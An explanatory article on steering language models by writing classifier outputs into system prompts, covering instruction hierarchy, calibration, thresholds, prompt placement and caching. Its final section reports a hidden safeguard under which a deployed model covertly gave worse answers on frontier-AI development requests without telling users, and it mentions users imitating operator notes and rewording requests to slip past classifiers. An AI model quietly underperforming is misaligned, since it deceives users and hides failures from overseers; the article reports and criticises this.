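# Steering a language model with classifier outputs written into its system prompt

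## System prompts, classifiers and the order of instructions

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. The operator, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, usually steers it with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation about what the assistant is for, which subjects it covers and what it should leave alone. Some operators also run a second, usually much smaller model, called a classifier, on each incoming message. The classifier assigns the message to one of a fixed set of categories, and the operator's software writes the result into the system prompt before the language model answers. The language model then receives the user's question together with a note on what kind of question it probably is, and often a rule for questions of that kind.

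Suppose a user asks a health-information assistant how many tablets of a common painkiller she can take in a day, and the classifier returns "medication_dose, 0.82". The system prompt's rule for this category is to give the information printed in the medicine's leaflet and refer the user to a pharmacist. An operator has good reason to want such a rule, because a model can understand the task and still get the dose wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, lists incorrect medication dosages among its examples of these execution errors.

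Whether the rule works depends on how a language model receives its instructions, which is less orderly than it looks in a chat window.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each request, software joins the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message in that order, with special markers between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that carry structure and no linguistic content. The convention for placing them is called the model's chat template.

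The documentation of OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the template for the company's gpt-oss models, gives a full example. Each message consists of a start marker, a header with the role of the message's source, a marker that separates the header from the content, the content itself and an end marker. The model receives all this as a list of numbers, in which each marker is a single number (200006 for the start marker, 200007 for the end marker). The input ends with a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model's reply is what it generates next. The format has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Tool messages hold the output of programs that the model has called, such as a web search or a weather lookup.

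The term "system prompt" does not refer to the same part of the template in every model. In gpt-oss, the text that most people call the system prompt sits in the developer message, while the system message holds the model's identity, the date and a setting for how long it should reason. Llama 3's template, reproduced in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has a system slot for the operator's text and no developer role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how the same role is written with entirely different marker sequences in different model families. Some templates have no system slot. For models with such templates, *PORTS* (2026), a work on choosing tools for language models, put the system text at the front of the user's instruction, so that the operator's rules and the user's question shared one message. "System prompt" is therefore best understood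 by its function, as text that the operator puts first and intends to outrank what the user writes, whatever label the template gives it.

The model keeps nothing between requests, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the application sends the first question and its answer again with the new one. The operator can therefore change the system prompt from one message to the next. A system prompt that is rebuilt each time from templates and current data is called dynamic. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) provides a notation for such prompts. In that notation, a system message can combine fixed instructions, a list of available tools, and the date and time at the current step. It can also contain conditional blocks, which add text only when a variable, which could be a classifier's label, has a certain value.

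Users seldom see any of this. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. The user with the painkiller question would ordinarily not know that software had labelled her message, or that the label had changed the instructions given to the model.

### Which instruction wins

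When several parties write into one sequence, their instructions can conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed resolving these conflicts by rank. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool outputs. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, which reserve unrestricted access (kernel mode) for trusted code. They wrote that language models of the time in effect ran every instruction in kernel mode, including instructions found in a web page.

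Rank matters only when instructions diverge. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals and constraints of the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. Their example is a chatbot that sells cars. A user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A request to become a gardening helper or explain some fluid dynamics is misaligned, and the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse. A model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be hard to subvert but nearly useless, since following users' instructions is most of its job. For the health assistant, a request to answer in Polish is aligned, while a request to drop the pharmacist is misaligned.

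OpenAI's *Model Spec* uses a finer scale. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and then guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should gather every candidate instruction, then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking one, any that a later instruction of equal rank replaces, and any that look like mistakes.

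Under the *Model Spec*, lower-ranking text also should not change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal, a logical argument or an invitation to play a role. This matters a good deal for rules that a classifier has triggered. In one worked case, a developer has told an algebra tutor not to give full solutions, and a student demands one. The approved reply starts on the problem with the student and asks for the first step. Under the medication rule, too, the user still gets help, in the form that the operator chose.

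All of this describes how a model ought to behave, but nothing in an ordinary model's architecture enforces it. Wu and colleagues trace this to the first step of the computation, where the model converts each token *x* into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the row for *x* in a table **E**. The result, **E**[*x*], depends on the token and not on who wrote it, so "tablet" in the operator's rule and "tablet" in the user's question start out as the same vector. The model also receives each token's position, but it has no separate channel for authority, and the later layers process all tokens by the same procedure.

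What remains is inference from context. A conventional model, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, explain, has to work out from the surrounding text whether to execute a given token or merely process it, and it has to learn how to do so in training. They set this against other parts of computing, where a separation between executable and non-executable memory underlies the defences against several classic attacks. (They and Wu's group have both built models in which a token's role does alter its vector; those designs, and training for the hierarchy, come up again where the causes of failure do.)

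Role markers help because training can teach a model to give precedence to the text that follows a system marker. But Wu and colleagues point out that only a handful of tokens carry the information about rank, and they expect the signal to fade over long inputs. Attackers who learn the markers can also try to exploit them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it, among other reasons because no training process can cover every situation. Models therefore learn to give the system prompt precedence but sometimes fail to do so, and how often they fail has to be measured.

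### What a classifier returns, and two ways to use it

A classifier outputs a label and, in most designs, a probability. Suppose the health assistant's classifier has four categories: medication doses, symptoms, appointments and everything else. It computes a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. "Medication_dose, 0.82" means that the classifier assigns a probability of 82 per cent to the first category and divides the remaining 18 per cent among the other three.

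That number concerns only the message's category, not how dangerous the message is. A harmless question about vitamin C tablets might well score 0.99, and a dangerous but oddly worded one 0.55. We can expect about 82 out of 100 messages with this score to be dose questions only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

The operator then has to decide what the result should do. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, write out the main options for guard models, which are classifiers that detect harmful or disallowed messages. Let *x* be the user's message, *g* the classifier, *f* the language model and *y* the response. Under hard gating, a message that the classifier marks as safe goes through as usual, and for any other message the system substitutes a fixed refusal:

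*y* = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = Safe; otherwise *y* = Reject(*g*(*x*)).

Some guard models add an explanation of the risk, which the system can attach to the refusal, but the user still gets a refusal. Under soft gating the language model always answers. The classifier returns a label *c* and an explanation *e*, and software joins them to the front of the message (‖ stands for joining two texts end to end):

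*x̃* = [Risk = *c*; Explanation = *e*] ‖ *x*, and then *y* = *f*(*x̃*).

The great advantage of hard gating is that the label determines the outcome with certainty. Users cannot argue their way out of a refusal, because the language model did not write it. But every false alarm also becomes a refusal. Huang and colleagues object that a cautious guard model will block requests that the deployed model's own rules permit. In the health assistant, a hard gate on dose questions would turn away a person who wanted to know what the leaflet says, and answering such questions is presumably a large part of why the assistant exists. Soft gating leaves the final decision to a model that receives the whole message and can disregard a label that plainly does not fit, though it can also disregard a correct one.

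The design of Huang and colleagues differs from the medication example in three ways. Their classifier supplies no probability, its main label separates harmful from harmless messages whereas "medication_dose" only marks a topic, and they put the advice in front of the user's query instead of in the system prompt. Under OpenAI's scale of authority, that placement would weaken the advice, because text inside a user message has the user's rank and a later instruction from the user can replace it. The same words in the operator's message would outrank anything the user writes. In a tool message, they would have no authority unless a higher instruction granted it. However, a model without a mechanism for rank may not follow this order.

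### From message to response

With these parts in place, the path of the painkiller question has four steps.

1. The message *x* arrives: how many tablets in a day?
2. The classifier returns its result, (*c*, *p*) = (medication_dose, 0.82).
3. The operator's software fills in a template and produces the system prompt *s*. It contains the standing instructions, the rule about leaflets and pharmacists, and a line with the label and the probability. (In a common variant the software uses the label to pick a rule and inserts only the rule.)
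4. The language model receives *s* ‖ *x*, with the markers in their places, and generates the response *y*.

Step 3 is ordinary code, so barring bugs, it always gives the same output for the same input. The uncertainty is in steps 2 and 4, which use learned models, and three things have to go right in those steps.

The label has to be correct. If the classifier files the question under symptoms, the model gets a note that points to the wrong rule, or to none. Next, the model has to apply the rule. It should treat 0.82 as enough to count this as a dose question, give the leaflet's figure and add the referral, without ignoring the note or overreacting to it by refusing. Finally, the model has to keep following the rule when the user argues against it. She may write that she is a nurse, or that the pharmacy is closed until Monday. Such claims are often true, but the operator's rule makes no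 exception for them, so the model should still give the leaflet's information and the referral, perhaps with a suggestion of where to find a pharmacist at the weekend.

In terms of probability, the chance that all three hold is a product:

P(label correct) × P(rule applied, given a correct label) × P(rule survives, given both).

With an invented value of 0.9 for each of the three factors, the product is about 0.73, so the system is noticeably less reliable than any one of its parts. But 0.73 would underestimate how many users get an acceptable answer, because many language models would mention the leaflet and a pharmacist without any label, and plenty of users never argue. The factors also affect one another. The classifier reads the same message that contains the argument, so a long plea about night shifts and closed pharmacies can change the label before the language model starts its reply.

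A response that meets all three criteria can still give the wrong number of tablets. The rule requires the model to give the leaflet's figure, but unless the operator supplies the leaflet, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

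## Turning a classifier's result into a system prompt

Between the arrival of the painkiller question and the first word of the reply, the operator's software has several jobs. It scores the message, calibrates the score, compares it with a threshold, picks a template and inserts the text. When the next message comes, it has to decide whether the rule stays. In pseudocode:

```
for each new message x:
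    z = classifier(x, recent_turns)       # one raw score per category
    p = softmax(z / T)                    # calibrated probabilities
    for each category c that has a rule:
        limit = off[c] if active[c] else on[c]
        active[c] = (p[c] > limit)
    notes = fill(template[c], c, p[c]) for every active c
    s = standing_instructions + notes
    y = language_model(s + history + x)
```

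A programmer could write this in an afternoon. The hard part is choosing the temperature *T*, the thresholds in `on` and `off`, the wording of the templates and where to put the notes.

Scoring also takes time, because the software needs the label to finish the prompt, but the delay can be short. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the guard model took less than 5 per cent of the language model's running time. Total time rose by about 3 per cent when one message in a hundred was harmful and by 8 to 10 per cent when one in ten was. This was partly because, in their design, the language model processes each flagged message a second time, with the advice attached. They also propose starting both models together and interrupting the reply if the guard model flags the message.

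### From raw score to probability

A classifier's raw scores have no natural unit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)), with the sum running over all categories *j*.

Many guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtain a probability from such a model by applying softmax to the raw scores of those two words alone. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it matches how often the label is right.

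To check whether the classifier's scores match how often its labels are correct, the operator needs labelled messages. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 messages that the classifier scored near 0.8 for medication_dose and finds that the label is correct for only 60. The classifier is then overconfident by about 20 percentage points, and a system prompt that contains "0.80" gives the language model a probability that is too high.

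The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the share of correct labels in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|.

If the 100 messages above made up a quarter of the sample and the other bins had no error, the overall error would be 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 per cent.

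Overconfidence is common in neural networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces some of it to training. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain, and large networks have plenty of capacity to do so. Two of the paper's tests sorted news articles by topic, which is close to what the health assistant's classifier does. The calibration error was 8.0 per cent on a collection with 20 categories and 0.9 per cent on one with eight. A topic classifier may therefore be well calibrated without adjustment, but the operator can't tell without measuring.

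Guard models do considerably worse. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve public datasets, and the lowest average calibration error on user messages was 14.4 per cent, for WildGuard. Several of the models put most of their predictions between 90 and 100 per cent confidence. WildGuard assigned a 99.5 per cent probability of "safe" to a user message that was a single blank space. It still classified messages written to get past safety training well, but its calibration error on them was 34.9 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and detect harm in general, and newer or narrower ones may be better calibrated.

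### Temperature scaling

The standard repair divides every raw score by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)/*T*).

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. To fit *T*, the operator takes labelled messages that the classifier did not see in training and finds the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood. As *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) sets out, this is the sum, over those messages, of −log of a probability, here the one that the classifier gave to the correct category:

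*T*\* = argmin over *T* of −Σ log *p*(correct category of message *i*; *T*).

A confident wrong answer adds a lot to this sum, so an overconfident classifier gets a *T* above 1. The search takes a fraction of a second because *T* is the only number to find.

In a classifier with just two categories, dose and other, a score of 0.80 means that the raw scores differ by log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. To lower it to the observed 0.60, the difference has to shrink to log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, which requires a temperature of about 3.4. In practice the fit uses all scores and will not match any one bin exactly. The same temperature lowers 0.95 to 0.70 and the painkiller question's 0.82 to 0.61, but raises 0.05 to 0.30. An overconfident classifier's low scores understate the chance that a message is about doses, which matters for an operator who wants to act on low probabilities.

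Temperature scaling never changes which category ranks first, so it doesn't affect accuracy, as Guo and colleagues point out. With two categories, it also keeps the messages in the same order by dose score. An operator who finds her threshold by trial and error can therefore skip calibration in the two-category case, since calibrating would only change the threshold she arrives at. She needs calibration if she calculates the threshold from how bad each kind of error would be, or if she puts the score itself in the prompt.

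Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error on the news articles from 8.0 to 4.1 per cent by fitting a temperature, and they often got much larger reductions in image classification. Liu and colleagues found little gain for guard models on user messages. WildGuard's error fell from 14.4 to 14.0 per cent, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1. But they fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. On that dataset, the original Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5 to 9.4 per cent, though this overstates the gain because they fitted and tested on the same messages. Still, the contrast suggests that a temperature fitted on other people's messages helps little, and that the operator should fit hers on her own traffic.

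Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled messages. It gives the guard model an empty input, measures the model's bias towards one label, and corrects for it. This helped most of the guard models on user messages but raised WildGuard's error to 24.1 per cent. That is probably because WildGuard gave a blank space a 99.5 per cent probability of being "safe", and correcting for so strong a bias multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200.

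Even a well-calibrated classifier goes wrong when the mix of messages changes. Suppose that half of the training messages were dose questions, while in real use only one in ten is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the correction from Bayes' rule. It is easiest to write in odds, where *b* is the old share of dose questions and *b*′ the new one:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

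A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Multiplying by 1/9 gives odds of 0.44, or a corrected probability of 0.31. The formula assumes that dose questions look the same in both settings and differ only in frequency.

### Setting the threshold from costs

With a trustworthy probability, the threshold follows from the cost of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm adds the medication rule to a message that was about something else, and the user gets a needless referral to a pharmacist. Let this cost C_false. A miss leaves a real dose question without the rule, at a cost of C_miss. If the probability of a dose question is *p*, the expected costs are

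- with the rule: (1 − *p*) × C_false
- without the rule: *p* × C_miss.

Injecting the rule is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the condition

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The denominator is the sum of the two errors' weights, which is easy to get wrong. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has an example where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. It cites Elkan's formula and gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula yields 1/6.

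With a threshold of 0.2, the software adds the medication rule even for a message that scores 0.3 and is probably not a dose question. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the loss from fraud would be so much greater. The software therefore has to test each category separately, as the pseudocode does, rather than use only the highest-scoring label. If a message scores 0.6 for symptoms and 0.3 for medication doses, a system that uses only the top label omits the medication rule, while the pseudocode would include it, possibly next to a rule for symptoms. The operator should also check calibration for the dose probability over all messages, because Guo's version of the expected calibration error uses only the highest probability for each message. With four categories, it can miss errors in the range around 0.2.

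Applying the threshold to overconfident scores causes serious mistakes. In the two-category example with a temperature of 3.4, a calibrated probability of 0.2 corresponds to a raw one of about 0.009. An operator who applied the 0.2 threshold to raw scores would leave out the rule for every message scoring between about 0.009 and 0.2, even though leaving it out would be expected to do more harm than including it.

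Estimating the costs is harder than calculating the threshold. C_miss should include only the harm that the rule would have prevented. If the language model already refers half of all dose questions to a pharmacist without being told, C_miss falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 1/3. Injection may also have a cost whether or not the label is right, such as a longer prompt. If that cost is *k*, the threshold becomes (C_false + *k*)/(C_false + C_miss), or 0.3 with the original C_miss of 4 and *k* equal to half of C_false. C_false depends on what happens to the message. A needless refusal is a much bigger nuisance than a needless referral, so an operator who also blocks messages would do so only at much higher scores. When the threshold is low and dose questions are rare, most injections may be false alarms.

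Many operators will not want to put numbers on how bad misses and false alarms are. They can instead try every threshold on a few hundred labelled messages and keep the best one. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guard model that rates the severity of a message from 0 to 100. It keeps the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged messages that deserved flagging with the share of harmful messages that the model caught. This gave an average F1 of 81.8 on user messages, a modest gain over the 80.3 from fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. However, F1 does not account for a miss being four times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who can estimate even a rough ratio would do better to weight the two errors by it and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total on the same messages.

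The cost formula does not apply to FlexGuard's scale, because its scores measure severity rather than probability. An operator whose policy depends on severity needs a classifier that measures it, because changing the threshold on a probability may not be enough. Ding and colleagues took guard models trained to separate safe from unsafe messages and chose a new threshold for each policy. Qwen3Guard's F1 still fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, which permits mildly and moderately risky messages. A plausible reason is that such a model can be equally certain that a mild violation and a grave one are unsafe, in which case no threshold will separate them.

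### Three ways to word the result

Once a rule is active, the template determines what the language model gets to see. The medication example could take any of these forms:

| Form | Text in the prompt | Left to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Label and probability | "Topic: medication_dose, probability 0.82. If the topic is medication_dose and the probability is above 0.2, give the leaflet's figure and refer the user to a pharmacist." | Comparing the numbers, judging whether the label fits, applying the rule |
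| Label and explanation | "This is probably a dose question. The safe maximum depends on the user's age and on her other medicines." | Judging whether the explanation fits, working out what to do about it |
| Finished instruction | "Give the maximum daily dose printed in the leaflet and refer the user to a pharmacist." | Carrying out the instruction |

The first form gives the model the most information. The model can weigh a probability of 0.25 against the content of the message, such as a question about a dose of fertiliser. But it also has to compare the probability with a threshold, which ordinary code does without error, and interpret a number whose meaning depends on calibration. If the rule is just "above 0.2", there is little reason to have a language model apply it.

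Huang and colleagues use the second form. Their software forwards plainly harmless messages without a note, but the explanations also cover harmless messages that the language model might answer badly. For example, a request for the live weather forecast for Paris gets the label "harmless", along with an explanation that the model has no access to live data and might present old information as current. A fixed list of labels could not cover every such warning. The explanation does not prescribe an answer, so the model can still decline, give a typical forecast for the season or name a website.

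Free text brings two problems that a fixed list of labels does not have. First, the explanation can contradict the label. During training, Huang and colleagues saw their model label a message harmless and then explain at length why it was harmful, because an early version of the reward checked only for the right keyword. They replaced the keyword check with a second language model that checks whether the label and explanation agree. Second, the explanation depends on the user's message and may repeat parts of it. If the software copies the explanation into the system prompt, the user's words can end up in the place reserved for the operator. Using a label from a fixed list or an instruction the operator wrote in advance prevents this.

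In the third form, code makes the decision and the model sees only the outcome. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such a measure, in which the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt if a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. The operator can review every sentence that might be added, and the model doesn't have to do any arithmetic. But the instruction doesn't convey the classifier's uncertainty, so a dose probability of 0.25 and one of 0.99 produce the same instruction, and the model can't tell that the first is probably a mistake.

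The system prompt can instead state a condition that the model can check against the message: "If the user is asking how much of a medicine to take, give the leaflet's figure and refer them to a pharmacist." A false alarm then does little harm, provided the model applies the condition correctly. With a threshold as low as 0.2, this seems the better default for a topic rule. Unconditional wording is safer when the operator wants the rule to apply every time the classifier flags a message.

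### Where the text goes

Huang and colleagues put their note inside the user's message, where it has less authority than it would in the system prompt. Their formula puts the advice before the query, but the template in their appendix puts it after, which would favor the advice if the two conflicted. The third option is to put a reminder later in the conversation, next to the newest message. The reminder keeps the operator's authority if the chat template allows a system or developer message at that point. Otherwise the software has to put it in the user's turn, where it loses that authority.

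Prompt caching is a reason to do the opposite. Many systems that run language models store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, which saves time and money. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one token means the stored results from that point on can't be reused.

Suppose the standing instructions take up 3,000 tokens and the earlier conversation 5,000. If the label is in the first line of the system prompt, the system has to process all 8,000 tokens again when the label changes. If the label is at the end of the system prompt, the system can reuse its processing of the instructions but not of the conversation. If the label is next to the newest message, the system can reuse its processing of all 8,000 tokens. It can do the same on the following request only if the software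 leaves the old label in place. If the software deletes the old label, the system has to reprocess everything after that point, which is usually only one message and one reply.

The form of the metadata also affects caching. A probability with two decimals in the system prompt would invalidate the cache on nearly every message, because the number keeps changing. A finished instruction would invalidate it only when a rule switches on or off.

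A compromise is to keep all the rules in the system prompt permanently and send only the label with each message. The rules then have the system prompt's full authority, and the cache stays intact. The system prompt has to specify that notes in a certain format come from the operator. If the label has to go in the user's turn, a user could imitate such a note, so the software would need to remove imitations from incoming messages. The model also has to find the rule that matches the label, which code could have done.

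### How long a label lasts

A label describes one message, but later messages may continue the topic or change it. Say the user gets her answer about the painkiller, asks "and with a glass of wine?", and then wants to move Thursday's appointment. The second message is still about taking the medicine safely, although a classifier given only those six words may well label it "other". The third has nothing to do with medicines. If the rule lapses after each message, it may be missing when the assistant answers the question about wine. If it stays for the whole conversation, the assistant may refer the user to a pharmacist when she asks to move her appointment.

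Giving the classifier the last few turns, as the pseudocode does, solves part of this, but scores near the threshold still cause flickering. With a single threshold of 0.2, dose scores of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.22 switch the rule on, off and on again, so the assistant's manner changes from one reply to the next. The remedy, as in a thermostat, is to use two thresholds, a higher one for switching on and a lower one for switching off. If the rule comes on above 0.2 and goes off only at 0.1 or below, it stays on through all three messages and goes off when the message about the appointment scores 0.03.

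Elkan's correction for a changed mix of messages can justify the lower threshold under the same cost calculation. Suppose one message in ten is a dose question overall, but one in five is among messages that follow a dose question. If the classifier's probabilities assume the overall share, each score after a dose question is too low. A score of 0.10 means odds of 1/9, and the correction multiplies them by (1/4)/(1/9) = 2.25, which gives odds of 1/4 and a probability of 0.2. An off threshold of 0.1 on the uncorrected scores is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.2 on the corrected ones. If follow-up questions are more common than that, the off threshold should be lower still. The correction is needed only to the extent that the classifier doesn't already take the earlier turns into account. A classifier that reads whole conversations and is calibrated on them would not need a second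 threshold for this reason, though its result might still flicker.

Two thresholds do not help when a score hovers between them, for instance at 0.12 for twenty messages, so the operator may also want to drop the rule after, say, five messages in a row that would not have switched it on. Some labels should outlast the topic, however. "Medication_dose" describes a question and can lapse when the conversation moves on. If a user has mentioned that she is pregnant, her pregnancy still matters when she asks about a different medicine ten messages later, and software that treats it as a topic label will drop it too early.

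If the note was a reminder inside the conversation, switching the rule off in code is not enough, because the note remains in the history that the software sends with every request. The software can delete the note, which reduces caching as described above, or add a later note that withdraws it. Neither removes the assistant's earlier replies. If three of them ended by referring the user to a pharmacist, the language model may well do so again even though the rule is off.

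## Classifier-triggered instructions in deployed assistants

Anthropic's 2025 post on safeguards for its assistant, Claude, which is the source of the spam and malware example, calls the added instructions "response steering". The classifiers are themselves Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of misuse, and several can run at once during a conversation. In a narrow set of cases the system stops Claude from responding at all, so the same product uses both soft and hard gating. The post gives no figures on how often either happens or how much the added instructions change the answers, so evidence about their effect has to come from controlled tests of injected advice.

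### Reminders in Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes the standing system prompts of its web and mobile apps, which show how it prepares the language model for classifier-triggered instructions. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, has a section on reminders that the company may send when a message triggers a classifier or some other condition is met. It lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. The same six appear in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November.

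In both versions, the section explains only the last of the six, the long-conversation reminder, which helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic appends it to the user's message, and Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The trigger is presumably just the conversation's length, which ordinary code can measure. The section doesn't give the wording, exact trigger, or position in the input for the other five.

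Anthropic therefore describes two placements, the system prompt for response steering and the user's turn for at least one reminder. In its published prompts, Anthropic addresses the risk that users will imitate these reminders by limiting what a genuine one can contain. It says it will never send a reminder that would reduce Claude's restrictions or have it act against its values. Claude can't check who wrote a tagged note at the end of a user's message, but it can tell that a note loosening its restrictions is fake. In the April prompt, Anthropic advised caution if tagged text encouraged Claude to act against its values. By November, it advised caution with tagged text in general, and especially in that case.

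Anthropic is testing system messages that developers using the Claude API can place in the middle of a conversation and set to expire at the next user message. An expired message stays in the history but uses no tokens, and Anthropic states that it doesn't invalidate the prompt cache. This would remove much of the conflict between authority, position and caching. A medication rule sent this way would appear beside the newest message, in the system role, and expire automatically. The operator's own classifier could decide when to send it. If a rule should last longer than one turn, the software would have to resend it each turn.

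Some conditional rules in Claude's apps don't depend on a classifier. The Opus 5 prompt has a permanent rule on over-the-counter medicines for children, which applies only if the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child, and not if they are a healthcare professional asking for work. If the person gives neither age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then searches the web for the product's label. If it can't find the label, it gives no number from memory and refers the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

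This is close to the health assistant's painkiller rule, and it also covers the case where the model has no leaflet to read from. However, every conversation includes the text, even when it is irrelevant, and the language model has to detect by itself when the rule applies. That trade seems reasonable for one such rule, but for fifty, a classifier that selects the relevant ones looks better.

### Banners and rerouting

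A classifier can also change what the user sees without changing the language model's input. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it fires, the user sees a banner pointing to a helpline or a trained professional. Anthropic attributes Claude's behaviour in these conversations to the standing system prompt and training, and does not describe passing the classifier's result to the model.

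The banner appears regardless of what the language model writes, and a false alarm does little damage, since a novelist who sees a helpline number can ignore it. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for a banner than for most injected rules. But a banner can't improve a bad answer. In the same post, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of its multi-turn test scenarios on suicide and self-harm, against 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. It ran these tests without the system prompt, so they measure the effect of training, not of the banner or the standing instructions.

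Some evidence suggests that the standing instructions matter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt while it worked on a fix in training. Changes to that prompt don't apply to the API, so an operator building a health assistant there would have to write and test their own instructions for such conversations.

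Fable 5 also uses classifiers to choose which model answers. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners, but adds classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The apps route flagged requests to the most recent Claude Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason and category for the refusal, but developers can opt in to the Opus fallback. Neither the routing nor the blocking relies on Fable 5 to follow an instruction.

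Anthropic uses standing text to help the model that takes over make sense of the situation. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that the user may have selected a Fable model and ended up with Opus 5, along with an explanation for users who ask. This text is the same in every conversation, so the model can't learn from it whether a reroute has happened in the current one. According to that explanation, the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

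### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had a different kind of safeguard for requests that targeted the development of frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or machine learning chips. According to the original system card, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the user would see no sign of this.

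The card named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods, but didn't specify when each applied. Prompt modification is presumably some form of the technique described here, used to make the answer worse. Steering vectors are numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

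Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the policy drew immediate criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. The revised card of 11 June describes a fallback to an Opus model, as with the other classifiers.

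One reason to hide such a measure is that a determined violator could use a visible notice to learn which messages trigger the classifier, then reword them until one gets through. Neumann and colleagues list preventing users from circumventing safety mechanisms among the legitimate purposes of keeping system prompts confidential.

I find the case against stronger, mainly because classifiers make mistakes.

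Suppose, as a hypothetical split, that one request in 10,000 is frontier development work and the classifier catches all of these, but also wrongly flags two in every 10,000 of the rest. The total matches Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent, and two thirds of the affected requests are false alarms. If the fallback is visible, a wrongly flagged researcher can rephrase, complain or use another model. If it is hidden, she gets poor code and may well blame herself, and the company never hears about the mistake.

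Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a broader objection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company trains for, asks the model to help as well as it can or be open about where it falls short. The hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system help less well than it could without saying so, even though the training target hadn't changed. A company could use the same method to make an honest model less honest on one sensitive subject or with one group of users, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

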